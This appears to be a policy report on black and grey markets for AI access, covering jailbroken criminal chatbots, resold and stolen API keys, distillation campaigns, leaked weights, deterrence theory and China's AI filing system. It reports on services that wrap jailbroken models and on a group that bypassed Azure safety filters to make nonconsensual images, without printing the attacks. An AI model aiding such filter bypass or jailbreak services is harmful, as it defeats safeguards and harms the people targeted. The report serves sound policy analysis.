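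By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they ran on, as part of a product change not aimed at criminals. The other two went offline when the websites hosting them shut down.

Companies with the power to remove a service often left it running. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to Poe and FlowGPT in the autumn of 2023, but 150 of the 198 apps remained available afterwards. One underground seller kept a demonstration copy on Poe throughout the researchers' observations, from July 2023 to March 2024, which clearly broke the site's rules.

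A newer service, Kriminal, has much the same design. According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, it operates on the open web and costs between $12.99 and $99 a month, with a limited free plan. It offers chat, code for attacking computer systems, and reports on people compiled from public sources. Some of the reports cost less than a dollar each. Its operators advertise it as an original model and deny that it is a jailbreak built around another company's API.

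The code of Kriminal's own website contradicts them. ThreatDown, a security company, found that the code lists xAI's Grok as the main model for every chat. It also lists OpenRouter, a lawful service that passes requests to many models, as the route to models from Mistral and Meta. The site also offers Anthropic's Claude for long documents, although the code doesn't show how the operators get access to it. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot what it was, it answered that it was Grok. Chatbots often misidentify themselves, so that answer alone would be weak evidence, but the list of suppliers is hard to explain unless Kriminal relies on other companies' models.

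ThreatDown describes Kriminal as one of the most popular tools of its kind. Its operators claim only about 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. Even if those figures are accurate, the business is small.

ThreatDown argues that renting everything makes Kriminal harder to shut down, because each supplier sees only its own part of the operation. The hosting company sees traffic and the payment company sees a cryptocurrency transfer, and neither can tell what the customer bought. The argument is convincing for those two companies but less so for xAI, which receives the requests and can close the account that sends them. The operators could open another account, so xAI would have to keep looking for new ones.

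### Discounted tokens and stolen keys

Much of the remaining trade is in access to models that the seller doesn't disguise. Providers charge API customers by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. The customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the account at the owner's expense.

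Researchers at Okta, which sells login software, found more than half a dozen services advertising cheap access to AI models on underground forums and messaging apps in 2026. Discounts on subscriptions ran from 70 to 90 per cent. One service, Poison Claude, charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price per token. Its operators said openly that they bought accounts containing the promotional credit that cloud companies give new customers, and resold that credit. A configuration mistake on the site let Okta see that it had 881 users. A second service, which claimed to use credits meant for start-ups, had fewer than 1,000.

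Some sellers imitate ordinary online shops. Gizmodo reported that vendors on the messaging app Telegram offered round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees. Buyers have to trust the seller to keep such promises. Okta describes one vendor who asked $40 for an account with an AI video company and falsely claimed that it would become a paid membership when the free trial ended. A well-known criminal forum had already banned the vendor, who had a history of defrauding customers.

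Stolen keys do more damage than misused free trials. Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked on cases in which criminals found keys that companies had accidentally exposed and connected them to a resale service within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the misuse. Unit 42 says victims are very unlikely to recover what the AI provider bills them. Because the customer bears the loss, the provider may have less reason to act quickly.

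Existing criminal law covers parts of this trade, depending on what the seller does. Someone who lets a friend use a subscription has probably only broken a contract, while someone who registers hundreds of accounts under false names may be committing fraud. Using a stolen key is computer fraud. Buyers may not know which kind of seller they are dealing with.

Okta reported Poison Claude to Cloudflare, which carried the site's traffic, and Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the site. As of 16 July 2026, Cloudflare had declined to act against a second address the service used. Okta also told Anthropic, which can block the underlying accounts without Cloudflare's help.

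### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented legal action against sellers of stolen access is a civil case. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, a group it calls Storm-2139, in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that they used API keys stolen from its customers to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. It alleges that they then used their own software to bypass the safety filters and made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

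Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and sold access; and users, who made the images. The complaint includes three users who got into the service but do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so Microsoft was prepared to sue users for unauthorised access alone.

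The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members speculated in their chat channels about who the unnamed defendants were. Some people, including suspected members, emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others in the group, and some members published the lawyers' names and personal details. In February Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign law enforcement. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal proceedings.

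It is unclear whether any prosecution followed. As of July 2026, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, describes the seizure of Storm-2139's websites but mentions no arrest or conviction. The list does include such outcomes for some other cases. For example, an Egyptian court sentenced members of a phishing group to two to three years in prison in February 2026, after Microsoft had seized that group's websites in late 2024. Prosecutors may still be investigating Storm-2139, or may have brought charges that the list leaves out.

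By Microsoft's own assessment, the seizure cut off the group's revenue. The company's evidence of deterrence is mainly frightened messages between members. Still, the case shows that a provider can do a lot before any criminal trial. Because the group's product ran on Microsoft's servers, the company could trace the misuse, cancel stolen keys and ask a court for control of the website, even though all four named defendants lived abroad.

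### The grey market in countries without official access

The largest group of buyers seems to be in China, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not officially offer their leading models. Okta found that Chinese-language offers appeared to be more numerous and much larger in scale than English-language ones. Anthropic says it withholds Claude from China for national security reasons, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by firms based in China.

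Chinese developers get around these restrictions through middlemen that they call transfer stations. The customer sends a request to the middleman's server, which passes it to the provider from an account that appears legitimate and returns the answer. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* lists professors, students, hobbyists and employees of technology companies among the customers. Customers commonly pay one yuan, about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens.

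Few middlemen run the whole business. Some suppliers gather accounts, others handle payments, and resellers buy access wholesale and repackage it for individual customers. Prices can be low partly because suppliers collect free credits and divide one flat-rate subscription among several people. Some also use stolen payment cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Her informal conversations suggest that agents also recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. Criminals may later use these recruits' identities for other frauds.

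Closing one account rarely closes the business, because the parts of this chain are separate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that the leading reseller of Claude on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions. One large middleman listed the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses. Bans raise such a business's costs, but if the middleman absorbs them, its customers may notice nothing.

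The trade is also nominally unlawful in China. Qian writes that Chinese rules require AI services to file with the government and undergo a security assessment, but most transfer stations skip these steps and go unpunished. Running a transfer station becomes riskier as it grows. A customer who uses a middleman breaks the American provider's terms, but whether anyone commits a crime under American law depends on how the middleman obtained the accounts.

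Buyers take several risks in return for the discount. The middleman can read everything they send, which for a programmer may include an employer's confidential code. The provider may cut off the account mid-project. The middleman may also secretly substitute a cheaper model. Qian reports that the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany audited 17 services that resell access. On a set of medical questions, a model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent, while the real model scored almost 84 per cent through Google's own API.

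Chinese developers also told Qian that some middlemen make most of their profit by selling records of customers' conversations as training data, but she could not verify this. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that her account relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. The evidence for model substitution is much stronger, because the CISPA researchers measured it.

A registration offence would do little about this market, because the companies that make the models Chinese customers want would register them. The customers would be getting unauthorised access to a registered model. The CISPA audit also shows a limit of the verification duty, since a buyer who checked that Gemini was on the register would not learn which model the middleman was really using.

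### Distillation campaigns

Some customers of these middlemen are rival AI developers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs and train their own models on them. It counted more than 13 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The companies mostly targeted Claude's strongest abilities, such as writing code, using software tools and reasoning through a problem.

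Anthropic said it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's collection while it was still under way. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic published its conclusions but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts.

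Other American developers have made similar disclosures. CNAS reports that Google detected a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract a model's reasoning, although Google did not explicitly name those responsible. OpenAI has named Chinese companies and says their methods change in response to its defences.

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations in February. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, some critics called Anthropic hypocritical because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work without permission, and others suspected that it wanted tighter regulation of its Chinese competitors. These criticisms concern Anthropic's motives and whether distillation is wrong, and largely do not dispute its account of what happened.

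How much the Chinese companies gained is harder to establish. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the exchanges amounted to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of training its R1 model where the model learns to imitate good answers. CNAS compares the two estimates and concludes that the exchanges were larger by orders of magnitude, even when divided among the three companies.

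An equal division would in fact give each company roughly 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, but the companies' shares were far from equal. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, and MiniMax for nearly four-fifths. If their exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek collected about 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 figure, while MiniMax collected far more than that figure. CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can measure the effect properly, because doing so would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data.

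Anthropic said that one network of middlemen ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Qian argues that American officials and companies have mistaken a general market for a system that a few laboratories designed for themselves. If she is right, closing the network would inconvenience many programmers as well as the distillers, and the programmers' demand would help bring it back.

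It remains unclear whether any of this is a crime. Fortune (2026) described the accusation as a violation of "corporate law", but in its statement Anthropic alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions and cited no statute. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or computer fraud, but that argument would not apply to distillation through an ordinary paid account.

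American politicians have started to treat the practice as a matter of national security. An April 2026 White House memorandum described industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish those entities.

The finished models are ordinary products that businesses can buy openly, not on a black market. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax release open-weight models, and CNAS notes that large American cloud companies offer these firms' models to customers. Anthropic can close the accounts used to collect the training data, but this does not remove what a competitor's model has already learned.

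### Stolen weights

CNAS says American developers have invested heavily in protecting their weights from hackers and dishonest employees, and that distillation bypasses these defences. A competitor that can get much of what it wants by querying a model has less reason to try to steal its weights. Even so, the original weights would be worth more than a distilled imitation, particularly to someone who wanted to remove the safety training.

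The best-known losses of model weights are leaks, and the copies circulated for free. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. NovelAI, which sells an image generator, lost its models in a break-in in 2022, and they also became available as a free download. These cases show that weights can be leaked or stolen, but they are not evidence of a market in stolen frontier models, because none of the models was the most capable of its day. Linwei Ding's theft from Google did not involve weights.

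These cases do not rule out the possibility that someone has stolen a frontier model. A government that stole one would have good reason to keep the theft secret and no reason to sell the model. The developer might not notice the theft, or might prefer not to tell its customers. Reporting rules would not necessarily reveal it either. California's frontier AI law, for example, counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

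A seller of stolen weights would also need somewhere to run them, unless the buyer had suitable machines. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory, more than a single AI chip currently holds. Many sellers would have to rent servers, so they would again depend on a lawful company. That company might not know what was running on its computers, whereas a developer that serves its own model sees every request. A buyer with its own data centre, such as a foreign government or a large competitor, could run the weights without renting servers.

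Meta asked websites to take down the leaked LLaMA files, but hobbyists soon built new models on the first LLaMA generation. One of these, Pygmalion-13B, is among the eight models that Lin and colleagues found behind the criminal services of 2023. FlowGPT hosted Pygmalion-13B and could have removed it from its site, but neither FlowGPT nor Meta could delete the copies on other people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, ended three of the criminal services by retiring the models they ran on.

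## When a penalty deters

Nobody can recall published weights, so a law against unregistered models would have to deter people from releasing them. Whether it succeeds depends on what they stand to gain, what they could lose and how likely they think punishment is. Economists have a simple model of this choice, and criminologists have tested parts of it, mostly on street crime.

### Becker's model

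The standard model comes from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, republished as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker did without special theories of the criminal mind. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, wrote the condition in a form that covers both kinds of penalty. A person offends if

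g > p(f + αx)

where:

- g is the person's gain from the offence;
- p is the probability of punishment;
- f is the fine;
- x is the length of the prison term;
- α is the sum of money that would hurt the person as much as one unit of prison time, such as a year.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. If the gain is no larger than that, the person obeys the law.

The model assumes that people know their gain before they act and have some estimate of the probability and the penalty. In this version they are also risk-neutral, so they treat a 5 per cent chance of losing $40 million the same as a certain loss of $2 million. The model includes other harms from punishment, such as a ruined reputation, only if they are added to the penalty.

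Suppose a reseller would gain $2 million by selling access to an unregistered model and faces a 5 per cent chance of punishment. To deter the sale, the penalty has to exceed $40 million, which is the gain divided by the probability. If the chance of punishment rises to 25 per cent, the threshold falls to $8 million. Any profits the court confiscates count towards these totals.

The probability in this calculation is the chance of punishment, which may be much lower than the chance of discovery. The criminologist Daniel Nagin points out in *Deterrence* that the chance of punishment is the product of several probabilities, one for each stage between the crime and the sentence. If investigators discovered 25 per cent of resellers, prosecutors charged 40 per cent of those and courts convicted half of the people charged, a reseller's chance of punishment would be only 5 per cent. Hiring investigators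 without hiring prosecutors might therefore achieve little.

Catching people is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker's model therefore implies that if all offenders were risk-neutral and could pay any sum, the cheapest policy would be to catch hardly anyone and impose enormous fines on those few. One problem is that many people dislike risk, so even a small chance of a ruinous fine is a burden to them. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *law, public enforcement of* (2008) explains that this burden can outweigh what the state saves on enforcement. A more basic problem is that most offenders could not pay such fines.

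### Offenders who cannot pay

Suppose the reseller's total assets, including the $2 million gain, are worth $3 million. A court can fine the reseller $40 million but can collect only $3 million. The expected fine is therefore $150,000 at a 5 per cent chance of punishment and $750,000 at 25 per cent, still well below the gain. Raising the fine beyond what the reseller owns makes no difference. A fine alone would deter this reseller only if the chance of punishment were at least two in three.

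The state can imprison offenders as well as fine them, but Polinsky and Shavell show that it should fine them as much as they can pay before adding any prison time. A fine moves money from the offender to the public, whereas a prison term hurts the offender and also costs the public money. If a court imprisoned someone who could still pay more, it could shorten the term slightly, raise the fine to match and deter just as many people at lower cost.

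Deterring the reseller with $3 million takes a total penalty of $8 million if the chance of punishment is 25 per cent. A fine can take $3 million, so prison has to make up the other $5 million. If the reseller would give up $1 million to avoid each year in prison, the sentence would have to be five years. At a 5 per cent chance, it would have to be 37 years, which hardly anyone would think just for a missing registration. Prison can therefore make up for an offender's lack of money, but it can't make up for the state rarely catching anyone.

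Prison may also deter poorer offenders less than richer ones. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a year in prison is a smaller loss to a poor person than to a rich one, because the poor person gives up less income. On that assumption, a short sentence would deter a technology executive more than it would someone who resells stolen accounts for a living.

Some offenders only appear unable to pay, such as a reseller who takes cryptocurrency and may have hidden most of it. Polinsky (2006) argues in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment When Wealth is Unobservable* that when courts cannot see an offender's wealth, it may make sense to imprison people who do not pay, because this persuades those with hidden money to produce it. Nagin describes a randomised trial that supports this idea, in which David Weisburd and colleagues tested ways of collecting overdue court fines and found that the imminent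 threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay.

The economics also supports reserving prison for people who are at fault. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) compares strict liability with a rule that punishes only those who fall below a standard of behaviour. If the state sets the standard well, people meet it to avoid prison, and the state imprisons nobody. Under strict liability, some people would still offend because their gain was large enough, and the state would have to pay to imprison them. This fits the earlier suggestion of a civil fine for a buyer who fails to check the register and a criminal charge for one who knowingly uses an unregistered model.

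### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Real offenders seem to respond much more to the probability. *Five Things About Deterrence* (NIJ, 2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary for policymakers of Nagin's 2013 research review, ranks the certainty of getting caught far above the punishment as a deterrent. Becker knew of early evidence for this pattern and explained it by supposing that offenders enjoy risk, since people who like a gamble mind a rare, heavy loss less than a frequent, lighter one.

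In his later chapter, Nagin picks out five studies of the threat of prison that he finds convincing. One is the trial on overdue fines. The other four tested heavier punishment for crime:

- California's "three strikes" law threatened people with two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of similar people with one such conviction, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
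- Richmond, Virginia, sent people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer. Researchers found no apparent effect on gun homicide.
- In Florida, offending barely changed when people turned 18 and became subject to adult courts.
- In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult prosecution thought jail for car theft had become more likely, by about 5 percentage points on average. The study found no convincing evidence that they offended less.

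Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters very few additional people. The first months of prison deter more than the tenth year. The evidence that policing deters crime is stronger. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled patrols in the places with the most crime, and calls about crime there fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Durlauf and Nagin tentatively argue, on similar grounds, for moving money from prisons to police. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment below its certainty and above its severity. Nagin is more cautious about speed, because few researchers have managed to measure it.

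A lawmaker choosing between a ten-year maximum sentence for selling unregistered models and a five-year maximum with more investigators should probably choose the investigators, although the policing research that supports this choice transfers imperfectly to AI. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being present before it happens, as sentinels, and less by catching offenders afterwards. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed much less, presumably because patrols had never done much to prevent fraud. Selling an unregistered model is more like fraud than robbery. The closest thing to a sentinel would be a customer or cloud company that checks the register before doing business.

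Certain detection deters people only if a consequence follows. Weisburd and colleagues called their result "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin notes that the name refers to jail cells rather than to certainty. If New York identified every unregistered developer in the state but took no action against them, it could still deter none of them.

### Research on companies

Evidence on corporate crime is weaker. For *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies, on offences such as pollution, price-fixing and breaches of workplace safety rules. They ranged from laboratory experiments and surveys about hypothetical offences to statistical analyses of official records.

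The reviewers pooled results as correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, and standardised differences (d), which give the gap between two groups in standard deviations. They coded both so that a positive number means less offending. The table gives their main averages from studies that compared people or companies at a single point in time.

| Intervention | Whose offending | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | Estimates |
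|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Individuals | r = 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 11 |
| Punitive sanctions | Companies | r = 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) | 10 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | r = −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.06) | 18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | d = 0.87 (0.44 to 1.30) | 8 |
| Several interventions together | Individuals | r = 0.10 (0.00 to 0.19) | 5 |
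| Several interventions together | Companies | r = 0.11 (0.01 to 0.22) | 6 |

Punishment alone had no reliable effect. Combining it with other measures, such as inspections, had a small effect, with a correlation of 0.11 that accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in offending. Across the review, 16 of 25 average effects pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Simpson and colleagues describe none of them as strong. The estimate of d = 0.87 is hard to trust, although it would normally count as large, because 18 other estimates of the same kind of policy average slightly below zero.

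All four significant results came from comparisons at a single point in time, which cannot separate cause from effect. If inspectors concentrate on companies they already suspect, for example, the most inspected companies will look the worst even if the inspections work. Studies with less rigorous designs also tended to report more deterrence. When the reviewers pooled the only two estimates that followed companies' responses to punishment over time, the average was −0.05 and not significant.

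These studies mostly measured the effect of weak enforcement, so they do not show that companies ignore penalties. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm done. Becker's model would predict little deterrence in those conditions. The studies provide little evidence about how companies respond to a large fine that they fully expect to pay.

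Several of the same researchers published a further review, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which analyzed 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Again, only combinations of measures deterred consistently. The researchers recommend regular inspections combined with some effort to cooperate with the industry or educate it. The two reviews overlap too much for the second to count as independent confirmation. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises research reviews, has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in *What Works?*

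### Five kinds of offender

Large developers are the easiest to deter because they have assets, named executives and products on public sale, so they cannot hide for long or claim to be unable to pay. The weakness in New York is the size of the fine. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, which are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer must register. McKernon and colleagues cite much heavier corporate penalties, though for much worse conduct than missing a filing. Pfizer's $2.3 billion penalty for promoting drugs for unapproved uses was about 4.6 per cent of its annual turnover, and Volkswagen's $4.3 billion penalty for cheating emissions tests was about 1.9 per cent. At those rates, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $23 million or $9.5 million.

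The developer also stands to lose more than the fine. A bank or hospital may refuse to buy from a supplier that is openly breaking the law. If a developer with $500 million in revenue lost 5 per cent of its sales, that would cost it $25 million, or 25 times the first fine. Investors may worry, and insurers and government customers may ask about the violation. Simpson and colleagues say that the risk to reputation can be a powerful deterrent for public companies, which may explain why a modest penalty sometimes achieves more than its size suggests. But this works only if outsiders hear about the violation and care about it, and customers may not care about a late form.

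Whether a $1 million penalty is too small also depends on what the developer gains by breaking the rule. New York's disclosure statement requires so little that almost no company would risk $1 million to avoid filing it. Developers would have a much stronger motive to hide information from a registry that could suspend a dangerous model. If concealing a test result protected $50 million in profit and the chance of punishment were 50 per cent, the total penalty would have to exceed $100 million to deter the developer.

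A cloud company can also pay large fines, but punishing it for every unregistered model on its machines would encourage it to search customers' private work or turn away lawful business. The narrower duty suggested earlier, to cut off a model after a warning from the registry, would avoid this and need only a modest fine. For example, if a customer pays $2 million for computing and the registry can easily see whether the service is still running, punishment is nearly certain. A penalty slightly above $2 million would then remove the company's reason to ignore the warning.

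Small resellers are much harder to deter. WormGPT, the criminal chatbot described earlier, took $28,325 in about eight weeks. Even if all of it was profit, deterring the seller would require a penalty of about $113,000 at a 25 per cent chance of punishment, and about $567,000 at 5 per cent, which is probably more than such a seller owns. An anonymous seller has no brand to protect and may live abroad. Prison would be a real threat if the police could find the seller, so tracing payments is likely to deter more than raising the maximum fine.

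Someone who publishes model weights for ideological reasons may not want money. Becker's model can accommodate this because it includes psychological as well as financial gains, but nobody can put a figure on the belief that AI should be free to all. A person who publishes under their own name and welcomes a trial already accepts near-certain punishment. Prosecution may even give a committed activist useful publicity. Others have careers and families and would hesitate, particularly employees of AI companies. Nagin suggests that the shame and lost prospects that follow an arrest may deter people more than the sentence does. That would help deter hesitant publishers, but not those whose friends admire the act.

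A state-backed group is nearly beyond the reach of criminal law while its members stay at home. If their government protects them, the probability of punishment is close to zero, so even a 20-year sentence deters little. Identifying them does not change this, because an American court cannot imprison someone it cannot bring to trial. Anthropic said that it had traced distillation accounts to particular employees of Chinese companies, but charges might only stop a few of them from travelling. A prosecutor can do more about the group's helpers in the United States, such as a cloud reseller that rents it computers, because those businesses have assets and owners within reach, though a group that runs stolen weights in its own government's data centre does not need such helpers.

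### Fines as a price

A company that can easily afford a fine may treat it as a fee for breaking the rule. Fines work almost this way in Becker's model. He asks how many offences society should permit, and he would set fines so that offenders pay for the harm they cause and the cost of catching them. Anyone who gains more than that from an offence has reason to commit it. This makes sense for some pollution, where stopping a discharge can cost more than the damage it does.

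Accepting a fine in place of compliance makes less sense for a register than for pollution. Money can compensate the public for dirty water, but a developer that pays a fine and stays unregistered still has not told officials what they wanted to know. Polinsky and Shavell also note that some scholars would not count an offender's gains as a benefit to society. On that view, the state should aim for fuller, perhaps complete, deterrence rather than an efficient number of violations.

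Fines can also change how people think about a rule. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have begun to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff. AI companies have lawyers and regulators to consider, so they may not react as parents do. But at least one seller, the Chinese middleman mentioned earlier, already sees penalties this way and lists banned accounts among its operating expenses.

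A larger fine helps, especially one that rises with turnover and with each repeated violation, as McKernon and colleagues recommend. It is better still to ensure that a developer cannot continue the violation by paying the fine. Their main sanction does this by allowing business customers to use only registered models, so an unregistered developer cannot lawfully sell to them even after paying. New York's small daily fine works much more like a fee. The law forbids an unregistered large developer to operate, but the company could keep operating and pay the fine each day unless the state took further action.

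### Penalties that are too harsh

Very heavy penalties can weaken deterrence by making punishment less likely. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems excessive, and noted that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English courts seldom carried out the death penalty for lesser crimes. Suppose a penalty of $8 million comes with a 25 per cent chance of punishment, so the expected penalty is $2 million. If raising the penalty to $20 million made prosecutors and juries so reluctant that the chance fell to 8 per cent, the expected penalty would drop to $1.6 million.

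Becker offered this as a possibility but did not measure it. It seems most likely where the defendant is sympathetic. Under Senator Hawley's bill, a student who wilfully downloaded a Chinese model could in theory face 20 years in prison. Many prosecutors would decline to bring that case, and some jurors would look for a reason to acquit. Even when juries convict, judges can sentence far below the maximum, as Linwei Ding's judge did. A well-advised offender will pay more attention to sentences like Ding's than to the statutory maximum.

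Harsh penalties also change what offenders do. Someone who faces ten years for an unregistered sale has more reason to destroy records, use false names and move abroad than someone who faces a fine. If selling an unregistered model carried the same sentence as selling one to a terrorist group, the law would give a seller who had already committed the lesser crime no extra reason to avoid the greater one. Economists call that extra reason marginal deterrence. Simpson and colleagues conjecture that too much regulatory pressure may make some companies defiant.

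Severe penalties may discourage self-reporting most of all. A developer could discover in March that fine-tuning had taken its model over the compute threshold in January. The company has good reason to report this if the penalty for late registration is a small fine, but its lawyers may advise everyone to say nothing if the chief executive could go to prison.

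## How well people comply with registration laws

The compliance rate of a registration law is the number of people or products registered divided by the number that should be. A registry can count the first number, but the second is often a guess because people who ignore the law do not identify themselves. This weakens estimates for AI services, guns and foreign lobbyists. Estimates for clinical trials are much better because sponsors usually list a trial publicly long before its results are due.

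### China's filing rules for generative AI

China has the closest thing to a working model registry. Its interim rules, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), keeps the list of successful filings. According to a guide from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, provincial officials pass each filing up to the CAC, which publishes a number for every service that succeeds. An app that only calls a model already on the list needs a lighter registration with the local regulator.

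China's filing system requires more of a company than Hadfield's proposal would. The Chinese lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026) write in *企业AI备案了吗？* that a filing usually covers the model's origin, training data, safety measures and content controls. Providers must also respect "core socialist values" (ABC Color, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026). The system is therefore closer to licensing than to registration. That gives companies more reason to avoid it, but the Chinese state also has far more control over its internet than New York does.

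By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had filed nationally and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The pace during the year can be worked out by subtracting the earlier totals in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the lawyers' article and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

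| Period in 2026 | New national filings | New local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| January to April (four months) | 120 | 95 |
| May and June | 120 | 68 |
| July and August | 124 | 133 |
| September and October | 133 | 224 |

In April the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, and unfiled and unregistered services were among its first targets. National filings then ran at about twice their earlier monthly rate, and local registrations kept accelerating. Some app makers had apparently misunderstood the law. 朱 and 吕 describe an unnamed company that built a filed model into its product and assumed that the model's own filing was enough. Local inspectors disagreed and told it to comply. But registrations would probably have risen somewhat without the campaign, because the market was growing quickly. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) reported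 more than 700 million users in June, up from 602 million six months earlier.

Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these totals because, as ABC Color points out, they count neither models nor companies. China had 10,740 companies working on large models, AI agents, robotics and related fields in June, but many of them sell nothing that the rules cover. The enforcement figures don't give a compliance rate either. In the first stage of the 2026 campaign, regulators took action over more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, about ten times the number of entries on the two lists at the end of April. But they were also looking for weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels, and they did not say how many of the 14,000 were unfiled. The figure for a similar campaign in 2025 was just over 3,500, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products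 since April* (2025).

China's rules on algorithms, which also govern these filings, allow fines of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) for a company that refuses to correct a violation. Losing access to customers matters more. During the 2026 campaign, Beijing's regulator took down a batch of apps and their operators' accounts, according to 經濟通's *內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*. A year earlier, Shanghai had enlisted 15 large platforms, including the shopping site Pinduoduo, to remove unfiled and otherwise unlawful AI products. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that the platforms and AI companies there had removed more than 2,700 agents by June 2025.

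Private companies also do some of the routine checking. Huawei's app store now checks for AI filings, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所. The CAC requires an app to display the name and filing number of the model it uses. This comes close to the verification duty that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, except that the app store checks on behalf of everyone who downloads the app.

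Large foreign companies with products on open sale have complied. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024. In China it appeared on the CAC's list in July 2026, alongside Samsung's Galaxy AI. Apple therefore sold iPhones in China for about 21 months without a feature it advertised elsewhere. The filing may not account for the whole delay, but Apple waited rather than launch without filing and risk a $14,000 fine. In November Apple added tablets and laptops to its filing, according to a headline carried by 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

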